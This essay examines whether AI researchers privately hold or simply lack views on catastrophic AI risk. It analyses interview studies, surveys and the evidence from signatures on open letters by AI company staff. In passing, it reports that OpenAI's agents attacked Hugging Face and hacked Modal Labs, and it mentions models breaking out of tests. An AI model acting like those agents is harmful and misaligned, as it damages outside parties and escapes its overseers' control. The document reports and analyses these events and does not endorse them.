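Researchers may be unfamiliar with the arguments because their field rarely discusses them. If raising the subject can damage a career, supervisors avoid it and their students never hear the arguments. After some years, few researchers have a view to hide, even though people first avoided the subject out of fear.

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about AI that automates AI research and so speeds up its own improvement. All the interviewees from leading AI companies had engaged with such scenarios, and they said their companies encouraged regular internal discussions of them. The academics had often given the subject little thought. One doctoral student doubted that most AI researchers think about it at all.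 Another said that people who raise it in academic circles risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a researcher at one of the companies described a fear among academics of losing funding.

This evidence is only suggestive. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 people, only nine of them academics, and found ten of the 25 through personal contacts and recommendations. The person who made the remark about funding did not work in academia at the time and may never have. Some participants also pointed out that strong believers often leave universities for AI companies. If so, academics may discuss the subject less because those who stay find it less convincing.

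Forty-one of Gates's interviewees in 2022 said how they would like their colleagues' attitudes to change, and 18 of them wanted more concern for ethics or safety. Those concerns included everyday problems such as biased algorithms, so the 18 were not necessarily all worried about catastrophe.

Familiarity with AI alignment seems to have grown between the two studies. About 59% of researchers in Gates's interviews had not heard of AI alignment, while at most 33% in Field's survey had never heard of the alignment problem. The samples and questions differ, but public discussion of AI risk also grew enormously between the studies. If that discussion explains the change, many researchers had been unfamiliar with the subject because nobody had brought it up. People may simply have been busy with other things, so their silence would not show that they had avoided the subject out of fear.

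Accurate survey results may lead researchers to speak if they have stayed quiet because they misjudge what their colleagues think. But researchers who never formed a view would still have nothing to say, even if they never heard the arguments because others were afraid to raise them.

### Telling a hidden view from a missing one

Several observations could separate researchers who keep a settled view private from those who have none:

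| Observation | Settled view, kept private | No settled view |
|---|---|---|
| The same confidential question a few weeks later | Much the same answer | Often a very different answer |
| A survey that offers "I have not thought about this" | Few choose it | Many choose it |
| Conversations with close friends or family | The subject has usually come up | It has rarely come up |
| A strong new argument for or against | Usually a small change | Often a large change |
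| Credible protection from consequences for speaking | More people speak publicly | Little changes |

The most direct test is to ask the same people again, but nobody seems to have published one for estimates of catastrophic risk. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) came nearest in *Forecasting AI Progress*. In 2019 they wrote to all 352 respondents to the 2016 AI Impacts survey. Eighty-four replied, and the team could match 49 of them with their earlier answers. The group's combined forecast for machines that could do every task moved from 2062 to 2076, a change that was not statistically significant in such a small group.

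A combined forecast can also stay the same when individual answers change in opposite directions. Zhang and colleagues waited about three years before asking again, long enough for people to change their minds for good reasons. The forecast was also about timing rather than danger.

A better test would be to ask several hundred researchers for their risk estimates twice, a few weeks apart, and compare each person's two answers. It should also repeat a question on which they surely have settled views, such as which method works best in their own subfield, to show how much answers vary even then. Stable risk estimates would not be conclusive, because people might remember their first number or rely on the same general optimism both times. But if someone answers 2% in March and 30% in April, without important news in between, they were probably not hiding a definite estimate.

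Other evidence is needed to show why a researcher has no view. If fear keeps people from discussing the subject, researchers without a view should be most common in departments where members expect ridicule or lost funding. If they are just as common where everyone feels free to talk, lack of interest is a likelier explanation. Surveying researchers before and after they move from universities to AI companies would also help. The earlier survey is needed because those who already take the arguments seriously may be more likely to move.

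## Open letters and what signing or not signing shows

Open letters are the largest record of what people in AI have said about catastrophic risk under their own names, and signatures are easy to count and compare with survey results. But whether someone signs depends not only on how worried they are, but also on whether they like the letter's proposal, whether anyone asked them to sign, and how signing could hurt them at work. People who don't sign may disagree, be afraid to sign, have no settled view, or never have heard of the letter.

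### What a signature reveals

Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers and 400 of them are concerned, meaning they see at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. (The 40% is close to what AI Impacts found in 2023.) Suppose also that 10% of the concerned researchers sign an open letter about the danger, as do 1% of the others, perhaps as a favour to a colleague. The letter then has 40 concerned signers and six unconcerned ones, so 87% of signers are concerned. Of the 954 researchers who did not sign, 360 are concerned, or 38%.

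Without the letter, the best guess about any one researcher would have been 40%. That figure more than doubles if the researcher signed and falls by only two percentage points if they didn't.

In general, if a share *p* of the field is concerned, a share *a* of the concerned sign, and a share *b* of the unconcerned sign, then

P(concerned, given a signature) = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

P(concerned, given no signature) = *p*(1 − *a*) / (*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*))

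A signature is strong evidence of concern here because concerned people are ten times as likely to sign as unconcerned people. A missing signature is weak evidence of a lack of concern because most people in both groups don't sign, 90% of the concerned and 99% of the unconcerned. A missing signature will be weak evidence for any letter that most concerned people leave unsigned, whatever their reasons.

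*A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reports that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed the 2023 statement on extinction when the Center for AI Safety released it. Suppose that all 350 were concerned researchers on AI Impacts' list of about 21,800, and that 40% of the list was concerned. Only 4% of the concerned researchers would then have signed, and 39% of those who did not sign would be concerned. The small number of signatures is therefore no evidence that researchers are unworried. It also doesn't show that the other 96% were afraid to sign, because the calculation would be the same if nobody had invited them.

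### Signers who did not share the letter's fears

The 87% is less certain than the 38% because it depends on how rarely unconcerned people sign. In *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), two MIT students asked people why they had signed the "pause letter". The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that warns of existential risk from AI, published the letter in March 2023. It called for a six-month halt to training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, and more than 50,000 people signed it in under two months.

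The students did the study for a course, and it has not been peer-reviewed. They emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public and nearly every early signatory connected with MIT. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions, and spoke to 21 signatories. The institute had personally approached hundreds of experts before publication, so these early signatories included many of the people whose names gave the letter its authority.

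Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a pause when they signed. A large majority also did not expect the apocalyptic scenario that parts of the letter warn about. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought the request and the reasons for it were both wrong. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

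They had signed for other reasons. Some wanted regulators to act or the public to pay attention. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious, since a company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals. Vardi valued the letter as the first public statement in which many technology leaders said AI was too important to leave to the free market.

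Most interviewees mentioned job losses, and many worried about misinformation, fraud or the power of a few large companies. Only a few shared the letter's focus on existential risk. One of them, the software researcher James Koppel, argued that even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity would be reason enough not to build more powerful systems. All the interviewees believed that AI development was moving too fast. Signing the pause letter was therefore good evidence that someone held that belief, but poor evidence that they feared extinction.

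If 8% of unconcerned researchers in the imaginary field sign instead of 1%, the probability that a signer is concerned falls from 87% to 45%, barely above the 40% of the whole field who are concerned. A letter that people might sign for several reasons can easily have this effect, because each reason brings in people who do not share the letter's main fear.

The study does not give signing rates, and its sample is too small and selective to estimate them. Some interviewees were not AI researchers. Signers with reservations may also have been especially keen to explain themselves after weeks of public argument over the letter. Someone who doesn't expect an apocalypse may still see a 10% chance of one. Vardi said doomsday was "not upon us", but added that he was not saying whether it was coming.

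Most interviewees spoke under their own names and approved how the paper presented them, so their answers were also public statements. Anyone afraid to admit worrying about extinction could have played down that worry again in the interview. This probably doesn't explain the whole result, because anonymous contributors expressed similar doubts about the letter.

### Signers who withheld their names

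In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). Four were current OpenAI employees and seven were former ones. All four current OpenAI employees and two of the former ones signed anonymously. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of any company to sign by name.

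The signers wrote that "broad confidentiality agreements" prevented them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies themselves. Ordinary protections for whistleblowers were not enough, they argued, because these focus on illegal activity, while no law yet covered many of the risks that worried them. They asked companies to make four commitments:

1. not to use contracts to ban criticism about risk, or punish such criticism by interfering with "any vested economic benefit", meaning pay or shares that an employee has already earned
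2. to create a verifiably anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation
3. to let staff raise concerns in public as long as they protect trade secrets
4. not to retaliate against anyone who publishes confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

Some of the signers stated that they "reasonably fear various forms of retaliation", given past cases in the industry, and six of them withheld their names. For these people, the gap between private and public views was real, and they attributed it to fear of retaliation. Low signature counts cannot provide this kind of evidence.

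It is less clear how much the signatories were holding back about catastrophe in particular. Their letter mentions human extinction, but also inequality, manipulation and misinformation. Confidentiality agreements mainly restrict what staff can reveal about their company, such as the results of an internal safety test. An employee could obey one and still tell a journalist that AI might kill everyone. A ban on criticizing the company could also cover that warning, because it is hard to give without implying that the company is acting recklessly. The contracts probably suppressed specific accusations more than general worry.

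Thirteen people are also too few to show how common the fear was. The most frightened employees may not have signed even anonymously, because somebody had to collect the signatures. Others may have felt free to speak and had nothing to add.

The Decoder reported that OpenAI had by then set up an anonymous hotline and a new safety committee that included its chief executive, Sam Altman. A hotline that reports only to the company would not meet the second demand, because the signers wanted their concerns to reach people outside the company's control.

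Some Google and OpenAI employees also stayed anonymous when they signed a letter in February 2026 supporting the limits Anthropic wanted to set on military use of its models. Engadget reported that about half of the more than 450 signatories, whose employment the organisers had verified, withheld their names. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reported that the two companies were negotiating to take up the arrangement Anthropic had rejected, so the signers were opposing something their own employers might do.

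They wrote that the government was trying to divide the companies, and that this would work only "if none of us know where the others stand". The Center for AI Safety had a similar purpose in 2023 when it published its *Statement on AI Risk*. The introduction describes severe risks as difficult to talk about, and the statement was meant to create *common knowledge* of how many experts take them seriously. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

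Publishing a letter would be a sensible remedy for pluralistic ignorance, but it does not show that the problem existed. Common knowledge can also help people who already know one another's views. Researchers who correctly believe that most colleagues want a slowdown may still wait for a public sign before saying that they want one too.

### Signing with the employer's approval

*Pacing the Frontier*, the largest letter of this kind from company staff, came out on 28 July 2026. A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its agents were behind the attack on Hugging Face and had also hacked another company, Modal Labs (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

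The signers warned of "a real risk" that AI capabilities could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to pace automated AI research, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, and Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reported more than 1,200 by the next day.

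Several top executives signed the letter, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Both companies then endorsed it, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. OpenAI wrote that the world might at some point need to pace the development of frontier models. Anthropic pointed to its own research on AI systems that improve themselves.

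Staff could sign anonymously. In a launch-day copy of the list posted by GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), 267 of the 1,134 signatories withheld their names.

| Letter | Employers' position | Signatories | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Right to Warn*, June 2024 | The letter criticised them | 13 | 46% |
| Letter on military AI, February 2026 | Reportedly negotiating a deal that the letter opposed | Over 450 | About 50% |
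| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter | 1,134 | 24% |

All four current OpenAI employees who signed in 2024 did so anonymously, while 272 of the 330 OpenAI signatories in 2026 gave their names. People may sign more openly when their employer approves, but the letters also differed in subject and in what they asked for.

Differences between companies only partly fit this explanation. On the launch-day list, 35% of Google's signatories were anonymous, compared with 18% at OpenAI, and thezvi mentions no endorsement from Google. But he mentions none from Meta either, and its share was also 18%, though of only 62 signatories. At Anthropic, 24% were anonymous even though the chief executive had signed. Some of those 128 people may have signed before they knew that, or may have wanted to hide their names from strangers on the internet rather than from their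 managers.

A company can have a low share of anonymous signatures because its nervous employees didn't sign at all. It would then look more open than a company whose nervous employees signed anonymously.

The signers also left 70 public comments on the site, which vary so much that The Decoder concluded signing did not mean agreement. Leo Gao of OpenAI called the situation a "deadly race" and wrote that survival required a coordinated slowdown. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, but wanted the option to slow down. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one. Grace Atwood of Anthropic wrote that slowing down meant moving more research into safety, not doing less of it. Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, thought good outcomes were the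 most likely but took the risk of catastrophe seriously.

All of them could honestly sign the same request. According to thezvi, this was deliberate, so that people could join without thinking a slowdown necessary or "having to endorse a particular view of the risks". He considers the letter a good compromise between saying more and attracting more signers. It is therefore a mistake to count its signatories as people who fear extinction. The same mistake was easy to make with the pause letter, but this letter does not mention extinction.

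An employer's approval can make signatures more or less informative, depending on who signs because of it. The table shows invented cases, all with 40% of staff concerned.

| Situation | Concerned who sign | Unconcerned who sign | Signers who are concerned | Non-signers who are concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original example | 10% | 1% | 87% | 38% |
| Signing is risky for everyone | 1% | 0.1% | 87% | 40% |
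| Approval removes the fear of signing | 60% | 5% | 89% | 22% |
| Approval also attracts people who want to please | 60% | 40% | 50% | 31% |
| The employer expects everyone to sign | 95% | 90% | 41% | 25% |

If an employer's approval only removes the fear of signing, most concerned employees will sign, so not signing suggests low concern. If managers encourage everyone to sign, a signature reveals much less about what the signer thinks. When nearly everyone signs, a signature reveals almost nothing, but a refusal suggests low concern.

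The actual numbers are very different from the last three rows. Andrew Trask, quoted by thezvi, divided the signatures on launch day by the number of employees on LinkedIn. About 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. These are rough estimates, and the signatories include recruiters, salespeople and at least one person from Google Cloud, which is not part of DeepMind. But even if Anthropic's leaders pressured staff to sign, at least nine in ten had not signed by that evening.

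The same percentages do not reliably rank the companies by how worried their staff are, because concerned employees may be readier to sign at some companies than at others. If 10% of concerned and 1% of unconcerned employees signed at every company, 98% of Anthropic's staff would be concerned, compared with 26% at OpenAI and 10% at Google DeepMind. But the figures fit equally well if 40% of staff are concerned at all three companies and 21% of concerned employees signed at Anthropic, 7% at OpenAI and 4% at Google DeepMind, with unconcerned employees signing at a tenth of those rates. The truth is probably somewhere between these two cases, but the signatures alone cannot show where.

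The organisers also seem to have concentrated on senior people, as thezvi notes, and many more than 4% of the biggest names signed. That focus could explain the higher rate even if senior staff were no more concerned than junior staff.

### Whether insiders understate their concern

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has long argued that people who worry about AI say less than they believe. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), published by MIRI, he urges them to state their views plainly and often, including when they work in AI policy. He argues that listeners pick up on social cues, so mentioning the danger as if it were embarrassing teaches them to find it embarrassing, and treating it as an obvious threat makes them more likely to take it seriously. He also suspects that people mistake their own discomfort at departing from a consensus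 for evidence that others would react badly.

Soares criticised *Pacing the Frontier* for "softpedaling". It begins by saying that AI could bring a dramatically better future but that this "is not guaranteed". He thinks experts are really divided between those who see a 2–20% chance that AI will destroy civilisation and those who see a chance above 90%. He argues that engineers who disagreed like this about a bridge would not open a joint statement by praising the better commutes it could bring. He also thinks the phrase "address emerging risks" is ambiguous, because readers may think of models that break out of tests while some signatories mean machines that displace humanity.

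Some signatories went further about six weeks later. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone, two colleagues publicly supported him (Fortune, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads work on alignment science there, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

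Coxon, Hubinger and Marks all signed *Pacing the Frontier* by name in July. The letter does not mention extinction, but all three were willing to talk about it in September. If their views had not changed much in between, the letter understated how worried they were. This does not mean they had been hiding anything, since they may have said the same things elsewhere before July, and someone can sign a mild text while holding a stronger view. All three work or worked at the company with the highest signing rate, so they are a poor guide to the other signatories.

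Marks's remark about senior employees is more useful to Soares's argument, because it concerns people some of whom have not spoken for themselves. But it is one person's impression of colleagues. Jon Wolverton, an engineer at Google, similarly wrote in his comment on the letter that most industry leaders see an "uncomfortably high" chance that things go terribly wrong. The surveys of safety researchers and effective altruists found that people can overestimate how alarmed others are.

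Soares thinks AI would wipe out humanity if people treated it with anything less than extreme caution, so he may hear a moderate statement as a timid version of his own view. Some people who speak moderately about AI are only moderately worried. Soares would need moderate speakers' private estimates to show that they understate their concern, and he does not offer any.

### Whether insiders overstate their concern

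Critics suspect that some signatories exaggerate their concern for commercial reasons. Top executives of three leading AI companies signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, and coverage in the Los Angeles Times (2023) raised the question of whether it was a marketing ploy. Warning that a product could end the world implies that it is powerful, which appeals to investors. Large companies may also welcome strict rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI expressed a related worry in his "conflicted endorsement" of *Pacing the Frontier*, writing that he firmly opposed *regulatory capture*, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage.

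*Pacing the Frontier* also served the companies' interests more directly. Axios compares the AI labs' situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by racing whatever its rivals do, although all might prefer that everybody slow down. An agreement that held back every company at once could spare them some of the cost of the race, so an executive could want one without being worried about extinction.

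These arguments establish a motive, but they are not evidence that anyone has misstated their beliefs. Warnings can also hurt companies by frightening customers and attracting regulators. The 267 people who signed anonymously gained no publicity for themselves, although their signatures added to the total. Marketing also does not explain why academics, few of whom had a product to promote, typically put the risk at 5% or more in the confidential AI Impacts surveys.

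Actions that require sacrifice are better evidence of what people believe than statements are. According to Axios, Altman described the hack as the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. A company that only wanted to look dangerous would be unlikely to stop training its models. But OpenAI also had ordinary reasons to stop, such as preventing its agents from attacking someone else, so we can't infer from the pause how likely its leaders think extinction is.

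Nobody has published a confidential survey of employees at the leading AI companies that either side could compare with what the same people say in public. Coxon's account of executives who express fear in private supports Soares, and critics have no comparable testimony from insiders that they or their colleagues claim to be afraid in public and laugh about it in private. But giving such testimony would mean accusing themselves or their colleagues of dishonesty, so its absence is only weak evidence that nobody exaggerates.

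The organisers of the next letter could collect much of this evidence by asking everyone who signs, and inviting those who decline, to give a confidential estimate of the chance of catastrophe. If signers of a mild letter typically answered 20%, the letter would understate their concern. Critics would have reason to suspect that dramatic warnings from the same people were exaggerated if the typical answer were 1%. Comparing the estimates of named and anonymous signers would also show whether the most worried employees are the ones who sign anonymously.
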